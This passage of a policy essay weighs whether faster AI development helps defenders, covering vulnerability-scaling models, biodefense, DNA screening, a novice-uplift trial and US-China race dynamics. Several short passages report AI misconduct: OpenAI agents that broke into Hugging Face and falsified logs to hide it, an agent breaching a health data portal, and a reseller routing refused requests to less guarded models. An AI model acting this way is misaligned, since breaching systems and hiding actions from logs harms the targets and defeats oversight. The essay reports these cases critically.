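The analysis so far assumes that the capability arrives all at once. In reality, attackers and defenders both keep improving, which might itself favor one side. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue that growing investment by both sides often helps attackers at first and defenders later, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

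The intuition comes from border walls, which do little good if they cover only half the border, because the enemy goes around them. A wall along the whole border is far more than twice as useful. France's Maginot Line didn't extend along the Belgian border, partly because of its cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap in 1940.

For software, they imagine a system with N undiscovered flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds B, each at random. The attacker benefits only from flaws the defender has missed, so the expected number of useful ones is A × (N − B)/N. If N is 100 and both sides always find the same number, the attacker can expect 9 useful flaws when each side finds 10, a peak of 25 when each finds 50, 16 when each finds 80, and none when each finds all 100.

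The same improvement in AI can therefore help attackers or defenders, depending on where we are on this curve. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought automated tools for finding flaws would have an ambiguous short-term effect, but that defenders would clearly win if the tools became able to find a large majority of a system's flaws, faster than programmers introduced new ones.

This could support going faster. If the middle of the curve is the most dangerous part, defenders might want to get past it quickly.

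The calculation makes three simplifying assumptions: each side finds flaws independently of the other, nobody adds new flaws, and each side's discoveries grow in proportion to its effort until no flaws are left. Garfinkel and Dafoe changed some of these assumptions, for example by including diminishing returns to effort, and found the same basic pattern. They also found that defenders do better when both sides tend to discover the same flaws, which they thought might happen with highly optimized tools. Some maintainers now get several reports of the same flaw within days, which seems to be an example of this overlap.

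The argument about speed depends more on another of the model's assumptions, that a flaw stops being useful to the attacker as soon as the defender finds it. A defender who has found a flaw but not repaired it is still open to attack. A plain-language version of the argument in War on the Rocks makes the same assumption when it says that the defender eventually discovers every flaw and leaves nothing to exploit.

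We can add repair to the model by assuming that defenders fix only a share r of the flaws they find. When each side finds x of the 100 flaws, the attacker has x × (1 − r × x/100) left to use. If r is 0.8, this number rises to about 31, then falls to 20 by the time both sides have found everything. If r is 0.4, it keeps rising, from about 10 when each side finds 10 to 40 when each finds 50 and 60 when each finds all 100. Whenever defenders repair less than half of what they find, there is no turning point, and every improvement in discovery that both sides share helps the attacker.

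About 12 percent of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported by November had a known patch. That share will rise as maintainers work through the backlog, so it isn't a final value of r, but it is far below half. Companies like Mozilla that fix most of the flaws they find may well be near or past the peak, so getting through the middle of the curve quickly could be a good idea for them. For a volunteer project with a long queue, going faster would mean more usable flaws without bringing them to an end any sooner.

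The pattern also isn't universal. Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce it. First, fully defending any one point stops attacks there. Second, defenders can cover every point if they spend enough. Third, attackers can find gaps at lower levels of spending. Fourth, the attack as a whole fails if it fails everywhere and achieves something if it gets through anywhere.

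Missile defense probably violates the second condition. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and 80 percent of interceptors hit, 2 missiles out of 10 get through. If both sides fire ten times as many, 20 out of 100 get through. The ship can't solve this by filling the sky with interceptors, because they would get in each other's way. Phishing, in which an attacker tricks an employee into giving up a password, may be more like missile defense than like software flaws, because there is no finite list of lies for defenders to work through. If so, better AI on both sides might favor attackers indefinitely.

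Their model also describes a single round in which both sides invest everything at once, so it leaves out head starts. They suspected that adding rounds wouldn't usually change the pattern, but had not examined this closely. A defender who goes first could find and fix flaws before the attacker begins, which reduces the risk in the dangerous middle. If the defender always finds twice as many flaws as the attacker and fixes them all, the attacker's peak falls from 25 useful flaws to 12.5. Giving defenders better tools than attackers have can therefore do more good than giving both sides better tools.

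Others have since questioned whether technology determines the balance at all. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance, pt 1* argues that technologies have no balance of their own and that results depend largely on strategy and geopolitics. It still describes some defensive acceleration as very promising for AI and biotechnology, if done carefully. *A theory of equilibrium in the offense-defense balance* argues that people adapt. For example, accurate long-range rifles made it much easier to shoot a president from a distance, but predicting many more assassinations would have been a mistake because bodyguards changed how they worked.

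Optimists sometimes cite the long-run stability of war death rates as evidence that such adaptation usually succeeds. O'Keefe (2024), in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, replies that deaths in conflict don't measure the offense-defense balance. States may avoid a war because attack has become too destructive. The rifle example is also limited, because bodyguards can change a president's route within a day, whereas a hospital may need years to replace its equipment.

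## Ask the same questions of biodefense

Engineers can send a software patch to millions of phones overnight, but a vaccine has to go through trials in people and then be manufactured, shipped and injected. Clean indoor air requires equipment in every building. An AI model that greatly improved cyberdefense might therefore do little for biodefense. Equally, slow patching in hospitals is no evidence that AI can't help design a better vaccine.

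The gap between knowing about a danger and being safe from it is also wider in biology than in software. Software has this gap too. When Anthropic launched its Cyber Mission in October, it admitted that Project Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough (Anthropic, 2026). But someone who finds a software flaw usually knows roughly what to fix, whereas someone who finds a dangerous virus may be years away from a vaccine. Biological attackers face physical limits too, since they need materials, equipment and laboratory skill.

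### What OpenAI and Anthropic propose

OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) presents the basic case. OpenAI expected its models to help design vaccines and drugs, but warned that the same skills, such as reasoning about biological data and guiding experiments, could help people with little expertise recreate a biological threat or help experts build a weapon. It expected upcoming models to reach the "High" level in its framework, at which a model could give novices with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating biological or chemical threats.

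OpenAI planned to train its public models to withhold detailed laboratory instructions, while giving vetted institutions more helpful versions. It also wanted governments and companies to build defenses "outside of AI models", including checks on orders for synthetic DNA and earlier detection of new pathogens.

In April 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model for the life sciences, and in May it began sponsoring access for selected developers of biodefense tools. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* calls this "defensive acceleration", meaning that frontier capabilities should "meaningfully advantage" the people who build society's defenses. This definition is closer to Buterin's idea than Altman's remark about patching, because it concerns defenders' relative position, though it leaves out decentralization. The partners include Lawrence Livermore National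 Laboratory, which designs and tests possible treatments, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), whose 100 Days Mission aims to speed up vaccines against epidemic threats.

*Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, OpenAI's June 2026 action plan, sets a similar standard. It calls for AI capabilities that strengthen preparedness "faster than they increase risk". OpenAI promises to measure both misuse risk and defensive results, but the plan gives no figures for either.

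Anthropic's biological work is harder to classify as defense. Anthropic plans to work with the Gates Foundation to help screen vaccine candidates for neglected diseases and support outbreak detection. This is global health work that could also help respond to a deliberate attack.

OpenAI and Anthropic are contributing to a new British laboratory, which the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes as the world's first dedicated AI biosecurity organization. The government will provide £100 million, and the companies will provide up to £200 million between them. According to Stan's *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the companies' share consists of computing and model credits, access to models, and technical support, rather than cash. The lab can't use the credits to pay technicians or buy sequencing machines. The government had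 not named a director, a site or a start date. The government's wider biosecurity initiative includes another £65 million for surveillance and medical countermeasures, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*.

Defenders could do nearly all of this for a year without a new frontier model. OpenAI mentions giving partners future life-sciences models, so better models are part of its strategy, but its plan doesn't argue that biodefense requires training general models faster. Pachocki makes that argument, and he includes engineered pathogens among the dangers that stronger AI should help people address. Whether he is right depends on what limits each kind of defense.

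### Detection and DNA screening

Early detection means noticing an outbreak before hospitals fill up, for instance by reading the genetic material in wastewater. OpenAI suggests using AI to spot anomalies and combine clinical, genetic and environmental data. A stronger model might help most with an engineered pathogen unlike any on record.

But a model can only analyze samples that somebody has collected. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that infections double every three days and a city tests its wastewater once a week. After an outbreak starts, the average wait for the next test is 3.5 days. Daily testing would cut that to half a day, and the city would catch the outbreak at half the size. A model that cut the analysis of each sample from one day to almost nothing would save about one day, and the outbreak would be about 20 percent smaller when the city detected it. A city that rarely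 takes samples should therefore probably fix that first. For a city that already tests daily, better analysis may be the most useful improvement left.

DNA screening has a different weakness. Laboratories order custom DNA from manufacturers, and manufacturers that screen look for dangerous sequences in each order before filling it. Fourth Eon Biosecurity, one of the developers that OpenAI supports, is building software that predicts what a sequence would do, which could catch new designs that match no known threat. Stronger models could improve these predictions, which will be needed more as AI tools produce more unfamiliar designs.

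However, if the companies that screen catch 90 percent of dangerous orders, raising that to 99 percent does nothing about companies that don't screen at all. A law could require them to. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes the first serious bipartisan bill in the United States to make screening mandatory, and treats policy changes as more consequential that season than improvements in AI tools. The physician Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, also points to gaps in American rules on DNA screening and risky research. For now, missing rules seem to be a larger constraint than the quality of the tools.

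### Clean air and protective equipment

Air filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light can work against airborne pathogens that nobody has identified yet, and are almost useless to an attacker.

The main constraint on air filters is getting them into buildings. A city that installs filters in 50 classrooms a week needs almost four years to equip 10,000. The city needs money and electricians, and it may need building codes that require clean air. AI might help engineers design cheaper or quieter equipment, but they can try that with existing AI models.

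The supply of masks and other protective equipment depends on factories and stockpiles. Few people buy respirators between pandemics, so manufacturers have little reason to keep spare capacity, and a government that wants it has to pay for it. A model could help predict where supplies will run out, but the prediction alone wouldn't produce more masks.

These defenses can also lose out on funding. *Biosecurity Frontiers*, a British competition that closed in June 2026, offered up to £2 million for detection, AI for medicines and diagnostics, and protective systems that don't rely on drugs. That is 1 percent of the value of the AI companies' pledges to the new laboratory. But it was only one small competition, and the government is separately putting £1 billion into physical research capacity through its *Network of National Biosecurity Centres*. Still, someone free to spend £200 million on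 whatever biodefense worked best might not spend it all on AI.

### Vaccines and treatments

The case for a stronger model is better for medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs. A new drug takes roughly 10 to 15 years to go from the discovery of a biological target to approval in the United States, according to OpenAI figures in Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). Only one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials is approved. If a model chose candidates well enough to raise that to one in five, developers would need half as many trial programs for each approved drug, which would relieve the constraint without making any single trial faster.

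In an emergency, though, the design may be the quick part. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid vaccine within days of the virus's genome being published in January 2020, and American regulators authorized the vaccine that December. A model that produced the design instantly would have saved a few days out of about eleven months. Moderna could move that fast partly because scientists had studied related coronaviruses for years. Designing a vaccine against a pathogen from an unfamiliar family might take much longer, and a stronger model could then save more time.

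Trials, factories and delivery come after the design and need their own investment. The *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report* records the opening of a Moderna plant at Harwell for vaccines of the same type. The British medicines regulator will also work with the new AI laboratory on how to regulate AI-designed medicines. Measures like these can shorten the stages that a better design does not speed up.

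Better data may matter as much as better models. In *Public Data for Health*, Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) announced more than $125 million in OpenAI Foundation grants for scientific datasets. They note that AI can make discoveries in parts of mathematics without new data, but they expect many remaining breakthroughs against disease to come from combining new models with more observations. One project will create data for predicting how the body absorbs drugs, which could reduce the failure rate in trials. OpenAI itself has endorsed three biology bills in Congress (The Straits Times, *OpenAI backs Bills in US Congress on AI and biological weapon threats*). Judging by their titles, two of them are about biological data.

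The long timelines also weaken the argument for speed. Finishing an AI model three months early shortens a ten-year drug program by at most 2.5 percent. In the head-start model, that rarely changes whether defenders are ready in time. The three months matter more for a vaccine program that takes only months, provided that the lack of the AI model was what was delaying it.

### Specialized tools and general models

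Biologists already have specialized AI tools for tasks that general models were not built for. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Stanford University and the Arc Institute used two such models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to design complete genomes, 16 of which became working viruses that killed bacteria. Red Queen Bio, a startup, uses AI to design antibody drugs against dangerous pathogens. It has raised $36 million, according to TecnoAndroid's *Red Queen Bio*, and Under30CEO's *Startup Funding News* says OpenAI led its first $15 million round. Investors can fund a particular defense like this whether or not anyone trains a stronger general model.

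Biology offers some support for the premise that a more capable general model helps defenders. GPT-Rosalind is a specialized model, but it probably benefits from general progress in reasoning. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 made one common laboratory procedure 79 times more efficient. However, a large gain in one procedure speeds up a vaccine program only by as much as that procedure was delaying it.

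Specialized tools can be used for attack as well as defense. Hindustan Times notes that a relatively small model trained on detailed biological data could design viruses that kill bacteria, but also toxins. This supports the premise that some of the threat will come regardless of what frontier developers do, but it also means that defenders may be able to respond with small models too.

### Evidence on misuse

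*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best experiment on whether language models help novices in a laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together imitate the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

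Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2 percent) completed the three tasks that formed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 people with only the internet (6.6 percent).

This doesn't show that the models were useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with models and 19 percent without, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. There are also signs of a modest benefit. People with models did better at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and 68.8 percent of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimate that models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean that models made success less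 likely, to 2.62.

Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model. Watching someone handle cells may teach more than reading instructions, and models often gave wrong answers on the task that required exact genetic sequences.

These results support only limited conclusions. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials, so the trial left out obstacles that a real attacker would face. But it also tested beginners with models that are now more than a year old, and an expert with a newer model might gain much more. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial, though the funders had no authority over its design.

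The developers' own judgments concern different people and newer models than the trial did. OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, while the trial was running. That judgment is compatible with the trial's results because OpenAI's threshold concerns novices with basic relevant training, and many of the participants had less than that. OpenAI also concedes that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions".

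Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 addresses more capable attackers. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but had not crossed the company's CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. These are a company's assessments of its own product, so they are weaker evidence than an independent trial would be.

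Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* summarizes five cases of actual use from Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse. Anthropic said the work could support weapons development, which is a weaker claim than saying anyone was building a weapon. In one case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning work on bird flu. Safety classifiers kept the researcher from using Anthropic's more capable models, and the company estimated that the weaker ones provided only limited help.

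Another case shows the limits of such controls. A service that resold access to Claude automatically sent rejected requests to other models with looser safeguards. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator came back under new identities, Business Standard reports.

This evidence supports the defensive argument less than it might seem to. If attackers' main obstacle is a lack of laboratory skill, the threat from AI is less urgent. If stronger models can replace that skill, training one sooner may also make the threat arrive sooner. To measure how much defenders gain, a developer could give a stronger model to randomly chosen vaccine teams and compare how soon they and the other teams have a candidate ready for human trials.

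### When defensive research creates the hazard

Scientists can sincerely want to protect people and still make something dangerous in order to study it. Biodefense has a long history of this.

In September 2001, The New York Times disclosed several secret American projects for assessing biological threats. In Project Clear Vision, the CIA built and tested a copy of a Soviet bomblet designed to spread germs. In Project Bacchus, the Pentagon built a small germ factory from commercially available equipment to learn whether a terrorist could do it unnoticed. The factory used harmless organisms. In Project Jefferson, the Pentagon planned to recreate a modified strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had described, to see whether the American vaccine worked against it.

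Officials defended the projects as necessary and legal. Protecting soldiers against a weapon is hard if nobody on their side understands it, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 allows work on dangerous organisms for protective purposes. But the treaty also bans equipment designed to deliver them for hostile purposes, and critics thought that building a bomblet came too close to what it bans. Secrecy made matters worse because other countries could not tell that the purpose was defensive. This is Jervis's problem of distinguishing defense from offense. A rival that learned of such a project could easily have used it to justify its own.

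The dispute over gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities, is about openly published science. In 2011, two research teams reported making bird flu able to spread through the air between mammals. Supporters said such work shows which changes to watch for in nature and helps vaccine makers prepare. Critics said an accident could start the pandemic the researchers wanted to prevent, and publication could help someone start one deliberately. The US government stopped funding some of this research in 2014 and allowed it again in 2017 under a new review process. The possibility that such research caused Covid, which Buterin raises and others dispute, has made the argument more bitter.

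DEEP VZN, a program of the US Agency for International Development, tried to avoid surprises by searching for unknown viruses in wild animals. The agency announced it in 2021 and budgeted about $125 million over five years. Supporters hoped that learning which viruses might infect people would let countries strengthen surveillance and begin work on vaccines before an outbreak. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, objected that a public list of viruses likely to cause pandemics would also be a list of weapons for anyone able to make a virus in a laboratory. Fieldworkers could also catch a virus during the search. The agency ended the program in 2023.

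The critics' case against DEEP VZN was strong because the danger would have come long before the protection. Once scientists publish a finding, anyone can read it, but a vaccine against a virus that has never infected a person has no customers and nobody to test it on. If vaccine makers could respond to every finding within weeks, the program would look much better.

Similar thinking still has defenders and critics in government research. CGSR (2026), a research center at Lawrence Livermore, summarizes work by the former US health official Robert Kadlec, who concludes that governments should treat the spread of high-containment laboratories and secretive state-linked research as a security problem. The same summary covers Glenn Cross and Seth Carus, who argue that advances in biotechnology don't automatically lead to new national weapons programs. If they are right, a government should want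 specific evidence about a rival before recreating that rival's supposed weapon.

AI developers face a version of this problem when they build a dangerous capability in order to study or counter it. OpenAI excludes dangerous gain-of-function research, as the US government defines it, from the approved uses of its biodefense program. This rule is sensible, but applying it requires judging a project's real purpose. In one of Anthropic's five cases, a grant application described the researchers as civilians, but Anthropic found a link to a military research institute.

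## Test the claim about keeping ahead of adversaries

Supporters of the national-security version of the defensive argument believe a country is safe only if its AI developers stay ahead of those in hostile states. They care more about who has a model first than about what it does. Their fear resembles the fear of a rival's secret program that has led governments to copy weapons in the name of biodefense.

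### What supporters of a lead have said

Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose plan for a race Buterin criticized, argued in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that AI systems could plausibly do the work of AI researchers by 2027 and would then quickly design superintelligent successors. He argued that a lead of even a year or two at that point could be as decisive in war as the American-led coalition's technology was against Iraq in 1991. He expected the US government to take charge of the final stages, and he accused AI labs of guarding their secrets so badly that China could easily steal them.

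In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. It also called for multiyear government contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies, and priority for their supplies.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, begins by claiming that the United States is racing for "global dominance" in AI. It predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. It also includes measures that would protect people no matter which country leads, such as sharing information about AI threats and requiring federally funded institutions to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders.

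Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, repeated the claim throughout 2026. In June he called China getting ahead America's biggest risk on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins, according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI* (2026). He made the defensive argument most explicitly on November 20, when he said that Chinese models are dangerous and that "the best defense for the U.S." is for American labs "to continue at the frontier" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). Infobae's *Donald Trump y Xi Jinping acordaron mantener el control humano* (2026) adds that he called the labs America's shield. The same day, President Trump said that "whoever wins SI wins". SI is short for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI.

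Companies make the claim too. In 2026, the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton called for "cyber overmatch", a military term for superiority so great that an opponent cannot compete. The firm sells cyber services to the US government, which is a reason to look for independent evidence, though it doesn't make the claim wrong.

### The best case for a lead

Some of the danger is well documented. In February 2024, American agencies and several allies reported that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group working for the Chinese government, had broken into the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organizations, and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis, because its choice of targets made little sense for spying. China denies involvement.

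Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations, and that Claude had done 80 to 90 percent of the work. A few of the attacks succeeded.

Anthropic worries that a Chinese lab could build a model like Mythos Preview first, and hackers like these make that worry more serious. The Chinese government could keep such a model secret, so defenders wouldn't know which flaws it had found.

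A lead may also help in negotiations. A government that is behind has little to offer a rival in return for restraint, and the rival has little reason to stop if it expects to win. Aschenbrenner hoped that a clear lead would let the United States offer China a share of AI's peaceful benefits in exchange for limits. He also wanted the leader to have enough of a lead to "cash in" part of it to get safety right. A developer that is 12 months ahead can spend four months on testing and still be eight months ahead, but one that is only two months ahead would fall behind. Like Anthropic's similar argument, this one works only if the leader does slow down.

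A weakness of the bargaining argument is that the rival may not wait for an offer. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a state expecting another to gain permanent dominance through AI would have reason to sabotage the project, perhaps by attacking its data centers. They therefore opposed a Manhattan Project for AI. A rival that might negotiate when facing a modest lead might attack to prevent an overwhelming one.

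Whether a lead would protect people depends on what the adversary is doing, what the leader would use its lead for, whether the adversary would slow down if the leader did, and whether the leader's own system might be the greater danger.

### What is the adversary doing, and how do we know?

Bessent told CNBC that "any SI-based attack that you see comes from these, the Chinese models". That is false as stated. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's models, and the Chinese group that Anthropic caught was using Claude. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* also reports Australia's statement that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Attackers probably use Chinese open-weight models too, and nobody can withdraw those models from them. But an official who wants to base policy on Bessent's claim should say how many attacks there were, which models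 the attackers used and how much harm the attacks did.

The evidence about Volt Typhoon is much better, because investigators examined the hacked networks and published the group's methods. The group often got in through known flaws in network equipment, then used stolen passwords and the administrators' own tools. It hid its traffic by sending it through old office and home routers that no longer received updates. This shows that the threat is serious, but anyone who cites it as a reason for a stronger AI model should explain why replacing the routers and installing existing patches wouldn't help more.

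Evidence that China has good AI developers is also different from evidence that its government is racing to AGI. In 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the US-China commission had offered almost no evidence of such a race. Chinese developers' models trail the American frontier by months, which shows serious competition. But we would want to see something like a dedicated budget, a large reserved supply of chips or orders from the leadership as evidence of a national race to superintelligence.

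American officials also disagree with each other, and sometimes contradict themselves, about how close the race is. Trump says that the United States is leading "by a lot". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in building its own AI chips. If they are right, the United States could keep its lead for some time without hurrying. Better methods can make up for some of China's chip shortage, but an official who says both that the lead is large and that the United States must not delay at all should explain how both can be true.

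### What would a lead be for?

A lead protects a water utility only if someone uses the time to repair the utility's systems. Bessent says the labs will "provide us with the best defense", but a serious plan would specify which organizations will get access, what repairs they will make and how long the repairs will take.

Criminals mostly have to wait for a model they can download, buy or steal, but a state can use its own developers' best unreleased model. If open-weight Chinese models trail American ones by seven months but the Chinese government has access to an unreleased one that trails by four, American utilities have only four months before a Chinese state attack with an equivalent model becomes possible. Published lags may therefore overstate how much time defenders have against the adversary the argument is about.

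Some possible uses of a lead aren't defensive. The Action Plan's goals include setting global standards and gaining economic benefits, which are ordinary aims of national policy but don't make anyone's computers more secure. A government that uses its lead to build means of attack might deter its rival, or might convince the rival that it has to catch up no matter what. Outsiders can't easily tell how a government intends to use its lead, and the word "overmatch" is unlikely to reassure them.

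### Would the rival slow down if the leader did?

People who favor speed often assume that the rival will keep going even if their own side pauses. If so, a pause shortens the lead only by the length of the pause. If the United States leads by seven months and pauses for three while China keeps to its schedule, the United States is still four months ahead. It loses first place only if its pauses add up to more than its lead, though someone who believes that the true lead is two months would reasonably object to a three-month pause.

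If Chinese developers depend heavily on American methods and on distillation, they will slow down somewhat without agreeing to anything. But they may instead use the time to catch up. Chips give some evidence of how China responds to American policy. Bessent says that China has ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it can legally buy, because it is trying to build its own. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), Trump said that if America refuses to sell China chips, "they'll make them themselves". Restrictions can hold a rival back for years and still make it more determined to stop relying on the leader.

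In an agreed slowdown, each side would need to check on the other. A rival's statement that it supports AI safety is weak evidence that it would slow down, since it can say this without changing what it does. Better evidence would be a rival developer delaying a finished model because it failed a safety test, or a government letting foreign inspectors into a data center.

### A model of the race

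In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman showed how competition can make even a well-informed leader reckless. In their model, each team has a given capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its position in the race is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest position wins, and the chance that its AI causes a disaster is 1 minus its safety level, whatever precautions the other teams took.

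Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins safely, and one with e = 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, which are 0.8 and 0.6, and both have an enmity of 0.5. If the leader takes every precaution, its position is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, so the follower can win with any safety level below 0.8. Winning with a level just below 0.8 is worth almost 0.8 to the follower, compared with 0.5 if the leader wins safely. The follower therefore cuts its precautions and overtakes the leader.

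The leader therefore has to cut its own precautions until the follower gains nothing by overtaking. This happens at a safety level of 0.4, which puts the leader's position at 0.4. To overtake, the follower would have to cut its safety level below 0.2, so winning would be worth less than 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the follower doesn't overtake. The leader wins, with a 60 percent chance of disaster. Both teams would have been better off if the leader had won with full precautions, but neither can bring about that outcome alone.

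In general, when two teams know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety level is the lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

| Lead in capability | Enmity | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

In the model, doubling the lead reduces the danger exactly as much as halving the enmity. This supports Aschenbrenner's hope that a leader who is comfortably ahead can be careful, and it supports diplomacy equally. But if the leader goes faster and its followers become more capable by the same amount as it does, the lead and the danger stay the same.

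Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that adding teams can increase the danger. Surprisingly, better information about capabilities can increase it too, because a team that knows it is just behind knows that a small cut in precautions would put it ahead.

The model leaves out a lot. It has a single round in which one winner takes everything, and the teams can't sign an agreement, steal each other's work or share safety research. They also know how dangerous their AI is, whereas real developers may underestimate the danger. Most importantly for the defensive argument, nobody uses AI to repair anything, and there are no criminals. The percentages in the table illustrate how the incentives work but don't estimate the actual chance of disaster.

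### Could the leader's own system be the greater danger?

We can use the same values to compare racing with letting a rival win. Suppose a country that races will win with a safety level of 0.6. If it doesn't race, the rival will win and, without pressure, will reach a safety level of 0.9. Racing is worth 0.6. The rival's victory is worth 0.9 × (1 − e), which is 0.45 if e is 0.5 and 0.72 if e is 0.2. On these numbers, racing is better only if enmity (e) is above one third.

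If the rival would be just as reckless without competition, racing is better for anyone with any enmity toward it. The case for racing therefore depends heavily on how reckless we expect the rival to be when nobody is chasing it. Advocates of a lead usually discuss the rival's intentions at length but say very little about its safety practices.

VOA reports that the nearly 700 OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. No foreign government was involved. The incident shows that leading in AI doesn't guarantee control over it. But it was far less serious than what a hostile state could do to a power grid, so it doesn't show that American AI is the greater danger today.

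The difference would matter more with superintelligent AI. In a November 22 essay, Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. If he is right, Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins stops being true once AI is too capable for people to control, because no country would then be the winner.

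### Two races that were not what they seemed

The first atomic bomb began as a defensive project. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the following August Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb. In 1942, the German army gave up hope of building a bomb quickly. In November 1944, American investigators following the Allied armies found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from having one.

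The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project soon afterwards, because his reason for joining no longer existed. Almost everyone else stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States tested its bomb in July and dropped two on Japan in August. Their reasons for continuing included the ongoing war with Japan and, for some, the prospect of a hostile Soviet Union. These were new reasons, and the people who stayed hardly paused to consider whether they were good enough.

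This suggests asking supporters of an AI race, before the race goes any further, what discovery about China would lead them to slow down. If nothing would, their argument doesn't depend on what China is doing.

During the missile gap scare, many Americans were wrong about which country was ahead. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, they feared that it would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this fear by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. By September 1961, American intelligence analysts had concluded from satellite photographs that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for missiles that could reach the United States, which meant that the United States was ahead. The United States still went on to deploy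 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had caught up.

Neither case proves that today's claim is false. Both fears were reasonable at first, since Germany had excellent physicists and the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik. People also remember these cases because the fears turned out to be wrong. Dismissing warnings about Soviet progress would have been a bad mistake in 1949, when the Soviet Union, with help from spies inside the Manhattan Project, tested an atomic bomb about four years before the date the CIA had considered most likely.

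The evidence about AI is also more open in one respect, because anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model and test it, whereas American officials couldn't do that with a Soviet missile. But outsiders can't test a model that the Chinese government keeps to itself, so estimates of the most worrying capabilities still rely partly on guesswork.

### Is AI an arms race at all?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) attacks what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country has to give up safety oversight to win. He thinks this belief depends on three false assumptions: that a lead lasts, that regulation slows innovation a lot, and that racing without safeguards makes a country safer.

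On the first, he points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. This is a fair warning to anyone who promises permanent superiority. But a gap in test scores doesn't measure how many months behind the Chinese systems are, and scores also bunch together when a test becomes too easy. Later measurements still found Chinese models several months behind, which is long enough for some defenders to finish their repairs.

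On the second, Abiri argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment. He acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules and may not apply to AI. A rule that requires a month of testing will delay a model by up to a month, even if it also makes customers trust the model more.

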